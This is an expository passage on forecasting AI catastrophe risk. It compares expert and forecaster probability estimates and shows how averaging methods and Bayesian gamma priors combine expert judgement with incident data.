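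Experts differ by much more than that. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 22 domain experts and generalist forecasters who disagreed about AI discussed the risk of an existential catastrophe by 2100. The concerned group put it at 20% and the sceptical group at 0.12%, more than a hundredfold difference. Six forecasters at Samotsvety gave probabilities between 1% and 40% for an AI catastrophe. Their combined figure is 9.7%, but a simple average would be 17%, so the choice of averaging method can nearly double the result. One member estimated a 40% chance of superintelligent AI within ten years and a 70% chance that it would then kill at least a million people. Splitting the question this way lets readers see which step they dispute, although neither number comes from a record of past cases.

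Researchers can combine expert judgements with the data. To estimate the frequency of core melts, Apostolakis and Mosleh (1979) started from reactors' operating experience, including near misses. They then used Bayes' theorem to update the result with an official safety study's estimate, which they treated as one expert's opinion, allowing for critics' doubts about the study's credibility.

An AI forecaster could do something similar with the gamma prior. If a scenario analysis suggests one severe incident in 100 years and she trusts it fully, she might set a = 1 and b = 100. If she trusts it a fifth as much, she can use a = 0.2 and b = 20, which give the same mean rate. One severe incident in the next three years would raise her estimated rate to 0.02 a year with the first prior and 0.05 with the second.
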